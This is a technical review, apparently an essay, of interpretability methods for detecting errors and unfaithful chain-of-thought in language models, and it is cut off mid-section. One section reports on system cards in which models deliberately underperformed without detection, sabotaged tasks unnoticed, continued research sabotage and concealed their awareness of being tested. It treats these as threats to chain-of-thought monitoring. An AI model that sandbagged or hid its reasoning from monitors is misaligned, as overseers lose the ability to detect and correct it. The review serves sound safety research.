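| Tested on | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
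| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 69.59 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
| Boolean | 61.58 | 75.87 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K | 57.04 | 44.37 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scores 57.04 on word problems, below Energy, which requires no training. This is fairly strong evidence against a general signature of error, since word problems contain a lot of arithmetic. The classifier trained on Boolean expressions does worse than guessing on word problems, so the pattern it learned to treat as a sign of error is, if anything, slightly more common in their correct steps. Classifiers transfer somewhat better between arithmetic and Boolean expressions, perhaps because both consist of nested brackets.

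Training one classifier on all three sets restores most of the performance, and on GSM8K it slightly outperforms the one trained on GSM8K alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signatures are compatible because one classifier can learn them all. But that classifier has seen labelled errors from every task it was tested on. It has probably learned three separate signatures, and there is no reason to expect it to recognise a fourth. A developer who wants to catch errors in legal reasoning, for example, would first have to collect and label many of them.

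### Switching off multiplication

An attribution graph can help flag a wrong step, as a probe can, but it can also identify features that may have caused the error. In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7\*((5+9)+7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, partly because of an unusually strong activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation to feature 91814 in the last layer, which is strongly associated with multiplication. When they ran the model again up to the mistake and held that feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 \* 21 = 147, which is correct.

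They also fixed an error by doing the reverse. For -(5+(4\*9)), the model worked out 41 correctly but then subtracted it from -1 and answered -42. When the team amplified a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by -1 and got -41.

This is better evidence of cause than any AUROC, because changing one feature changed the reasoning that followed. It is still far from a repair method, and Zhao and colleagues say it is not a general solution. They report two successes, but not how many attempts it took to find them or what the same edit does to expressions the model already gets right. The edit could easily do harm, because the correct solution of the first expression needs a multiplication just one line later.

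Another problem is that the feature is in the last layer, where it can influence almost no further computation. Setting it to zero may simply stop the model from writing "Multiply", so that "Add" becomes the most likely word. Lowering the score of "Multiply" directly would be a good control. If that corrected the answer equally well, the graph would show where the wrong choice reaches the output, but not why the model made it.

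The team suppressed multiplication in one case and boosted it in the other, and they could choose the direction because they knew the right answer. An automatic method would need a fixed rule for choosing. A test of that method should cover several hundred flagged steps and count both the wrong steps it fixed and the correct steps it spoiled. The method would also have to do better than the same edit on randomly chosen features.

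### Would an ordinary probe do as well?

CRV's baselines included two ordinary probes, one linear and one a small neural network. They scored between 52.91 and 56.02, barely better than guessing. The case for attribution graphs would be strong if probes were really this bad at finding errors.

These probes give only weak evidence of what a well-placed probe could find. They read the average of the activations over all the tokens in a step, which could easily hide a signal present at only one of them, although using the last token alone worked slightly worse. On two of the three sets, the best layer for both probes was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before any attention head or MLP has acted on them. At that layer, the probes had information about which words the step contained but not about what the model did with them.

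The choice of classifier doesn't explain the gap. Plain logistic regression on the graph statistics scored 89.5 on arithmetic, 76.4 on Boolean expressions and 73.8 on GSM8K, about as well as gradient boosting. So the graph statistics contain information that the same kind of classifier didn't extract from the averaged activations.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, got far better results by choosing the position with care. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B additions such as "327+471=" and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so they concentrated on the first digit, where most of its errors occurred. In the late layers, the activations for the ten digits lie roughly in a circle, like the hours on a clock. One of their probes therefore projects the activation $x$ onto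 a plane, using two learned directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, and converts the angle into a digit:

$$\theta=\operatorname{atan2}(w_1\cdot x,\;w_2\cdot x),\qquad \hat{y}=\frac{10}{2\pi}\,\theta$$

One such probe predicts the digit the model is about to write, and another predicts the correct digit. If the two disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. The best detectors, some of which used small neural networks instead, were right more than 90% of the time on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, where guessing gets 50%.

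Probes can recover the correct digit even when the model is about to write a wrong one, but the probe might be doing the sum itself. Sun and colleagues checked this by probing layer 5 for the two numbers being added. Probes recovered their digits there with 88% to 100% accuracy, yet probes for the correct answer worked well only in much later layers. If a probe could add, it should have found the answer at layer 5 too. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a probe trained on 560 sums may be unable to learn addition from the early layers' representation of the numbers but able to complete it from a later one. Sun and colleagues make only the weaker claim that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the model doesn't fully use.

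Unlike CRV, these detectors kept working when the setting changed. After training only on bare sums, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of GSM8K problems that needed only addition. The two settings were more similar than they sound, because the model had to write every step as an equation, so the probe still had an equals sign to read.

The team then used the detector to prompt corrections. Out of 685 steps, it flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. For each flagged step, the team told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation. With the best wording, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Detection therefore worked much better than correction, and a calculator would have fixed all 178 errors. Since the model almost never spoiled a correct step, a useful next test would be to have it redo every step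 without a detector.

The share of alarms that were correct, 178 out of 200, also depends on how common errors are in the test set, where about half of the steps were wrong. Assuming that error rate, the detector caught roughly 52% of errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of correct steps. If errors were as rare as in CRV's arithmetic data, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

Sun and colleagues' 90% isn't directly comparable to the 54 that CRV's probes scored on arithmetic, because the errors differ. When Llama wrote 7 \* 14 = 98, the product was correct, but the model should not have multiplied at that point. A probe that compares the upcoming digit with the correct product would not have flagged this error. The missing comparison is with a probe trained on CRV's own steps and placed where the model chooses the operation or writes the result.

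### Predicting success before the first word

Some probes predict whether a model will reach the right answer before it has written any reasoning. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to make this prediction from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of maths problems, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each set. The model's answer was correct in half of the examples.

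The probe was right 60% to 76.4% of the time. Some of that is just recognising hard questions, which one can do from the text. To find out how much, the team trained the same classifier on BERT, an older language model that reads the question but has no access to the activations of the model being tested:

| Model and problems | Classifier on text only | Probe before writing | Probe after the full reasoning |
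|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

The activations help in every comparison, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test questions, each figure is uncertain by about plus or minus three points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. BERT is also a weak text model by present standards, and a modern model given the same question might well close the gap.

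For Llama on olympiad problems, the probe performs no better after the full reasoning than before the first word, so it can't be detecting a mistake in a particular step. More likely it measures how well the model can handle that sort of problem. This could help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, and researchers use related probes to end long reasoning early, but it doesn't locate an error. On algebra, the probe performs much better after the full reasoning, so there it may be picking up something about how the solution went.

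Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, looked for structure in the written reasoning rather than the model's internal computation. They drew graphs in which each step is a node and the links mark steps that support or contradict each other. A classifier trained on these graphs predicted whether the final answer was right with 65% to 89% accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. A much simpler classifier that used only the length of the reasoning reached 58% to 82%. When they removed the meaning of the steps and kept only the graph's structure, accuracy fell to about chance except on programming problems. These are graphs of text, so the results don't directly test CRV, but more studies of internal signals should include length as a simple baseline.

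Attribution graphs take a lot of compute by comparison. Zhao and colleagues' datasets contain about 290,000 steps, each needing its own graph, and they describe CRV as a scientific instrument that takes too much compute to check a model's reasoning in practice. No independent group seems to have repeated their error-detection results. The closest work, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), uses similar graph statistics on two smaller models, but to compare the layers where probes work well with those where they don't. CRV's advantage over probes remains provisional until someone tests it on another model against stronger probes.

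### Can a known mechanism predict failure on unfamiliar inputs?

CRV looks for signs of error without assuming anything about how the model should solve the task. If researchers already know how a model solves a task correctly, they can instead check whether it uses the same method on a new input, and suspect an error if it does not.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that a language model checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then says yes if both are true. Huang, Tao and colleagues made the inputs unfamiliar by changing irrelevant details of the question, such as replacing dollars with lira. The model's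 accuracy drops from 96% to 91% with a new currency, and to 80% with typing errors.

To find where the model stores such an intermediate result, they search for a small set of directions $Q$ in the residual stream. Copying only those directions from one run into another should change the answer exactly as the known mechanism implies:

$$r'=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{test}}$$

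Here $r_{\text{base}}$ is the activation from a question that the model answered correctly, $r_{\text{test}}$ is the activation from the new question, and $r'$ is the mixture that replaces $r_{\text{test}}$. This is again activation patching, but applied only to the part of the vector that holds one variable.

The test for a new question, called counterfactual simulation, copies the model's internal result from that question into many familiar ones. Suppose the model says yes to a price in lira. If it reached that answer in the usual way, copying its internal result for "above the lower bound" into a question about dollars should produce the answer the mechanism predicts. The score is the share of familiar questions in which this happens, or the average probability of the expected answer. The test doesn't require the right answer to the new question or a collection of the model's past errors.

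They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained on familiar questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. These are AUROCs on changed inputs, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, for one change in each of the five tasks. The confidence column gives the best of several versions:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
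|---|---|---|---|
| Price within bounds, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested. A detector that does well on its original test can do much worse when the questions change. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar questions, better than simulation, but 0.627 when the currency changed. It had presumably learned something that happened to correlate with correct answers in dollars. A variable that the model needs for its answer is more likely to stay correlated with that answer when the wording changes.

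This is probably the best evidence so far that knowing a mechanism helps predict failure, but a major limitation is that someone must already have found the mechanism. The multiple-choice exam questions range from law to algebra and share little beyond their format. On familiar inputs from that exam, simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence, which takes almost no effort to measure. Most of the tasks are also very short. A model comparing a price with two bounds has to get only one or two things right, and nobody has a comparable account of how a model proves a theorem.

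The result is consistent with CRV's poor transfer. Huang and colleagues changed only the surface features of a task, whereas CRV's classifier was trained on arithmetic and applied to word problems, which may require the model to use a completely different mechanism.

A mechanism can also affect a model's answer without helping to detect errors. In some early layers, copying the variable reliably changed the answer, but the variable hardly predicted whether the model would be right. The model probably computes it correctly nearly every time and makes its mistakes later.

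### Sparser activations on harder problems

A more general warning sign would not depend on knowing the mechanism. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, propose one: as problems get harder, the activity in a model's last layer concentrates in fewer dimensions. Their main measure is the share of the total squared activation held by the largest $k$% of the vector's entries,

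$$S_k(h)=\frac{\sum_{i\in T_k}h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those entries. The share rises with more difficult maths, more wrong options in a multiple-choice question, longer contexts, and passages that contradict what the model learned in training. They also trained a small model from scratch and found that its activations became dense again for material it had mastered, while unfamiliar material stayed sparse.

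The trend is consistent across several families of models, but Jin and colleagues say it is noisy for single examples. On MATH-500, the correlation between sparsity and difficulty is above 0.89, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the dataset has only five levels of difficulty. They also tested 10,000 problems with finer difficulty scores and found a p-value below 10⁻¹¹⁹. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value, and it would explain only about 5% of the variation. The pattern also becomes less stable when the model writes out its reasoning. Jin and colleagues used sparsity to choose worked examples that match a question's difficulty, and report that this beat standard prompting on MATH-500. That is a sensible use for a rough measure of difficulty, but sparsity would be a weak detector of wrong answers.

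### A competition to find fragile answers

A model that solves an olympiad problem may still fail the same problem when someone changes the names or adds an irrelevant sentence. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition to test whether participants can tell such fragile successes from robust ones. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for systems that solve unseen problems.

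Entrants receive a problem, a model that answers it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. To produce the true labels, mathematicians rewrote each problem as a template with a short program that computes the answer, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. A triangle problem, for example, becomes a function of its three side lengths. An answer counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the variants, and the organisers leave out unclear cases.

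The changes include rewording the problem, changing names, adding typos, and removing a premise so that the problem has no solution. Rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and adding typos to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers picked these cases to show that the variants work, so the cases don't indicate how often strong models are this fragile.

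The plan was for 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, with each test problem combined with at least eight models to give about 240 test cases. Entries are scored on accuracy. With that many cases, chance can shift a score by about six points either way, and probably more, because the cases share only 30 problems. One track covers the top models of any size, and the other is limited to models below 10 billion parameters so that training SAEs or transcoders is feasible for entrants. In the version on the website, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, entrants instead identify the robust model in each pair.

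The organisers' own baselines are only modestly better than guessing, which gives 50%. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe on the last token of the input was right 58.37% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but these results don't suggest that the probe provides more information than the model's uncertainty does. The rules also let entrants use token probabilities and other signals from outside the model. A winning entry might therefore involve no interpretability, so Štefánik and colleagues will need to compare the winners with methods that use only those signals. Entries were due in October 2026, and the workshop is on 11 December. No results appear to have been published as of 5 December.

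## Does the written reasoning match the computation behind the answer?

A chain of thought can go wrong in two ways. A step may be false, which CRV and the arithmetic probes are meant to detect, or the steps may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might remember the correct answer to a textbook problem and then write a valid derivation that played no part in producing it. Checking the algebra would not reveal this, and on a slightly different problem the model may remember the wrong number and write an equally neat derivation for it.

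Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match the computation behind the answer. Reasoning can also be wrong but faithful, if the model miscalculates, writes the miscalculation down and bases its answer on it. Correcting the written steps does little good if the model computes its answer some other way.

### Three ways to arrive at a decimal

Lindsey and colleagues, whose study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes the Dallas graph, found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in short arithmetic problems. When they asked the model for 5 times the square root of 0.64, rounded down, it wrote that the root is 0.8. In the graph for this prompt, features for taking the square root of 64 lead to the digit 8, so this written step matches the model's computation.

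They then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't compute without a tool, but it wrote down a value anyway. The graph shows no sign of a cosine calculation, and the model seems to have guessed a plausible digit. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring whether one's words are true.

In another version, the user mentions having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude now wrote that the cosine is about 0.8. In the graph, the 8 comes from the user's 4 and from the multiplication by 5 that is due next. The model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed, but the text reads like an ordinary calculation. If the angle is in degrees, the user is even right: the cosine is about 0.92, and 5 times that rounds down to 4. Someone who checked only the final answer would accept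 a solution whose main step the model had made up to fit. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76 and the answer is 3.)

The researchers tested this account by intervening. Suppressing the features along the path from the user's suggested 4 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they replaced the features for that 4 with features for 3, the model wrote 0.6, which gives 3 when multiplied by 5. As with the California swap, the model had to work out the new value itself, so this is good evidence for the account. The evidence that Claude guessed the other cosine is weaker, because it rests on the absence of a path in graphs that leave out part of the computation.

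Claude's descriptions of its own methods can be unfaithful too. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its graph showed one path estimating the sum while another worked out the last digit. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and separately learned to do it.

These examples come from a handful of prompts on one model, so they show that unfaithful reasoning exists but not how common it is. To measure how common it is, researchers need a method that can score thousands of solutions without a person studying each graph.

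### A detector that compares circuits with sentences

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, CIE-Scorer, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reusing the transcoders from CRV. They expected a graph of the computation to resemble a graph of the written argument when the reasoning is faithful.

Tracing the computation at every token of a long solution takes too much memory, so the method first picks a few tokens in each sentence. It drops those the model was most certain of, since they seldom involve a decision. For each remaining token, it substitutes another one, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures two effects: how much the sentence changes in meaning ($D_{\text{sent}}$), and how much the model's predictions of what follows change ($D_{\text{next}}$). The importance of a token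 is then

$$I=\tilde N\,(1+\beta\tilde H),\qquad N=\lambda D_{\text{sent}}+(1-\lambda)D_{\text{next}}$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty at that token, the tildes mean that both quantities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights that the researchers choose. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens and traces an attribution graph back from the last of them, counting only features at the chosen positions.

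A graph neural network, a kind of network that takes graphs as input, compresses each sentence's attribution graph into a vector. To represent the written sentence, the method averages the model's layer-15 activations over its tokens and converts the result to the same format. It now has two versions of the whole solution, each a graph with one vector $X(i)$ per sentence and a link $A(i,j)$ from each sentence to later ones, which is stronger if they are adjacent or similar. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs:

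$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[\alpha\big(A_1(i,j)-A_2(k,l)\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|X_1(i)-X_2(k)\|^2\Big]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $\pi_{ik}$ is how strongly the method matches sentence $i$ of one graph to sentence $k$ of the other. The first term penalises matched sentences with different links, and the second penalises matched sentences with different vectors. The method uses the matching with the smallest total. During training, it learns from human labels to give faithful solutions a small distance and unfaithful ones a large one.

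The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark of four question sets built by some of the same researchers. These results, in per cent, compare Shen and colleagues' method with CRV and with a language model that judges the text against a detailed rubric. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfaithful solutions caught.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer: accuracy | CIE-Scorer: F1 | Judge: accuracy | Judge: F1 | CRV: accuracy |
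|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0 | 60.8 | 52.9 | 59.4 | out of memory |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0 | 71.5 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 78.0 | 79.7 | 70.2 | 69.2 | out of memory |

CIE-Scorer also beat the other baselines on every set. Some of these alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others track how the answer's probability grows as the model writes. But its lead in F1 over the best of them is only 1.4 to 4.2 points. All its accuracies are whole percentages, as they would be if each test set held 100 solutions, and with so few, chance alone could move a score by eight or nine points. (A second table in the paper swaps the algebra and biomedicine results, though the runtime comparison supports the order given here.)

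A bigger problem is that the annotators could not see the model's computation. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as an argument that seems built to justify an answer already chosen, or steps that don't connect to the question. If a model remembered an answer and then wrote a perfect derivation, they would probably label the derivation faithful, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. CIE-Scorer's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with careful readers, which is useful but somewhat different from what its name implies.

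The distance between the graphs is also less direct evidence than it appears. Both graphs come from the model's activations, and Shen and colleagues used labels to train the method to give faithful solutions the smallest distances, which is the result they report. Only one of the 11 baselines, CRV, learns from labelled solutions, and none is an ordinary probe trained on the layer-15 activations with the same labels. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points when the team removed the graph neural network, so encoding the circuits seems to help, but this doesn't show that a good probe would do worse.

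The detector transfers between some subjects. When trained on the biomedical questions, it did about as well on logic as the version trained on logic. Transfer to or from algebra was poor, and F1 was mostly less than half of what the detector scored when trained on the subject it was tested on. CRV's signatures also transferred badly between kinds of problem, although those were signatures of error.

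### Deleting and resampling sentences

Some methods study the role of each sentence without tracing a circuit. The best-known example, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025), cuts a solution off just before a sentence, has the model write 100 new continuations, and examines those in which the model writes something different at that point. The sentence mattered if the final answers differ from those the model gives when the sentence stays in place. In maths problems, the sentences that mattered most tended to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step, while those that only carried out a calculation mattered less.

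Resampling takes a lot of compute because a solution with 100 sentences needs about 10,000 new continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a faster method, which hides one sentence from the model's attention and measures how the model's predictions change at every later token.

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced in June, keeps the written solution fixed. It splits the prompt and the solution into units, usually sentences, and deletes one at a time. After each deletion, the model reads the remaining text once, and the method records how probable each later unit has become. It then fits a linear model for every unit $y_t$ of the solution:

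$$S(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}\,[x_s]+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,[y_\tau]$$

$S(y_t)$ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit $y_t$. A bracket is 1 if that unit of the prompt ($x_s$) or of the earlier solution ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if it is missing. In the default version without regularisation, the fit is exact, so each coefficient is the drop in $S(y_t)$ when that coefficient's unit is missing. For example, if a sentence scores −0.2 normally and −1.4 without the user's hint, the hint's coefficient is 1.2. The 100-sentence solution needs only about 100 passes, plus one for each unit of the prompt.

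Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. They used a perturbation curve, which tracks how the model's output probabilities change as one removes the units that a method ranks as important. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored up to 15% to 30% better than the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model, and up to 70% to 165% better than asking a model which steps mattered. The test probably favours AttriCoT a little, because AttriCoT also estimates its scores by deleting units. AttriCoT can also underrate repeated information, because when two sentences state the same fact, deleting only one of them changes little.

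AttriCoT doesn't need access to a model's activations or weights, but it does need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide. In the cosine problem, deleting the user's sentence about getting 4 should make "0.8" much less likely, so AttriCoT could probably show, without a transcoder, that the supposed calculation depended on the hint.

Measuring only each step's effect on the answer could be misleading here. The final 4 does depend on the written 0.8, because the model multiplies it by 5. The step would therefore look important, and the chain might be judged faithful even though it gives a false account of where the 0.8 came from.

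The attribution graph shows how the model used the hint, by combining it with the coming multiplication, whereas AttriCoT shows only that the hint had an influence. This matters for repair, since suppressing users' hints altogether would also stop the model from using correct ones. Internals become more important when the cause of an answer, such as memorisation or a suspicion that the question is a test, isn't in any sentence that one could delete. Sentence methods can't help with reasoning that the model never wrote down.

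### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning gives developers a valuable way to notice a model's intention to misbehave. They warned that this monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their choices affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability a year later.

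OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the decline.

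OpenAI also measures how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, which it calls controllability. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the card's figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions to modify its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can rewrite its reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so unasked. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and says it misbehaves less than Sol overall. But according to Financial Express, some of the successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have had nothing to read. The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In its newer card, quoted on thezvi in *GPT-6.2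 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Some of the causes are things developers want for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their perplexity before fine-tuning is lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and pretraining is largely meant to lower it. Some architecture changes also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

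In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and wants every leading lab to publish perplexity for its own models. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its vector through the same layers several times before producing a word. If so, the model can do more computation between written tokens.

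The change matters because written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, another LessWrong post, describes a test of this on eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint took substantial computation, they had to write it out. As models learn to do harder computations without writing them out, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

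Anthropic's models provide more direct evidence of unwritten reasoning, though mostly from Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. In one test, the model had to continue a session that already contained small acts of research sabotage. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that it continued the sabotage 7% of the time, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those cases, it was also much more likely to act in ways that did not match its written reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in the current Claude Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to overturn its safety argument. Acting covertly is a different ability from solving problems without writing out the reasoning, so this supports the trend only indirectly.

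Anthropic also used a tool that describes Mythos Preview's activations in ordinary words. In *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that in about 29% of test sessions, the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not write this down. Deleting and resampling sentences could not have produced that figure. Unwritten reasoning is one reason the Anthropic interpretability team changed its priorities.

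Besides reading activations, a developer could replace a powerful model that writes little with a smaller one that writes a long chain of thought. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which the smaller model sometimes performed as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the developer would have to pay for the extra compute its long chains need.

Another option is to train models to write more informative reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its own output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance through training to fool a monitor. The method could considerably improve monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because reasoning can be highly informative about the answer without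 showing how the model reached it, as with the made-up cosine and the final answer of 4.

### What to check an internal reading against

A reading of the model's internals can be wrong too. The tool that describes activations in words might produce a plausible but false story, as the model did about the cosine. A probe meant to detect suspicion of being tested might instead respond to the formal style of test questions. If the reading disagrees with the chain of thought, we need independent evidence of which is wrong, and human opinions of the text can't provide it.

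Researchers could test CIE-Scorer on cases where they have planted a cause of the answer. They could ask each question twice, once with a hint from the user that points to a wrong answer and once without it. If the model gives the hinted answer only when it sees the hint, and never mentions the hint in its reasoning, then the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which models wrote elaborate false justifications after receiving incorrect hints, so such cases are not hard to collect. Running CIE-Scorer on them would show whether it detects a mismatch with the computation or only the sort of argument that readers distrust. The AttriCoT coefficient of the hint would be a simple baseline.

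Even this shows only that the suggestion mattered, not how the model used it. To learn how, researchers need interventions like the change from 4 to 3, which tested a specific prediction about what the model would write next. Similarly, they can suppress a model's representation of the suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

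Some cases don't fit a label of faithful or unfaithful. Claude reached "Austin" both through Texas and by a direct shortcut from Dallas. If it had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", it would have accurately described only the first of these routes. A better label would record how much the answer changes when researchers disable each route.

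## Can reasoning errors be corrected while the model runs?

A developer who finds the cause of an error may be able to fix it by steering the model instead of retraining it. The edits to Llama's multiplication features fixed errors on two expressions whose answers the researchers already knew. A usable repair has to work when the answer is unknown, and it should also leave correct answers unchanged and work better than asking the model to write out its steps.

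### Why models miscount parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the clearest case of a diagnosis that led to a repair. The study tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including four GPT-2 models and Meta's CodeLlama. Each prompt ended in an unfinished line of Python, such as `print(str(str(123`, and the model had to close the parentheses. These models have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so every prompt has exactly one correct next token. All seven models closed one or two parentheses without error. Most did badly on three and four, and no GPT-2 model ever closed four correctly.

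The team counted how often each attention head and neuron that contributes directly to the logits promoted the right token at least as strongly as the other three tokens. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads were right at least 70% of the time for at least one number of parentheses. Only seven of these reached 70% for more than one number, and only one did so for all four. That head was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. It mostly attends to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open.

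The model has a component that does the task better than the full model, but hundreds of other components also affect the logits, and most of them promote wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes a single parenthesis when its activation is negative and both three and four parentheses when it is positive, so it can help rule out one parenthesis but can't distinguish three from four.

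Here is how the wrong token can win. Suppose the right token is four parentheses, and the components add these invented amounts to two of the logits:

| Component | Four parentheses (right) | Three parentheses (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Unreliable head A | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unreliable head B | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Neurons | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Total with the reliable head doubled | 8.3 | 6.9 |

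The wrong token leads by 0.6, although the best component strongly favours the right one. Multiplying one head's output by $\alpha$ changes the right token's lead $\Delta$ to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\Delta+(\alpha-1)(a_{\text{right}}-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the two $a$ terms are that head's contributions. With $\Delta=-0.6$ and contributions of 3.0 and 1.0, any multiplier above 1.3 corrects the answer. Doubling unreliable head A would instead put the right token 1.7 behind.

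### Amplifying the reliable heads

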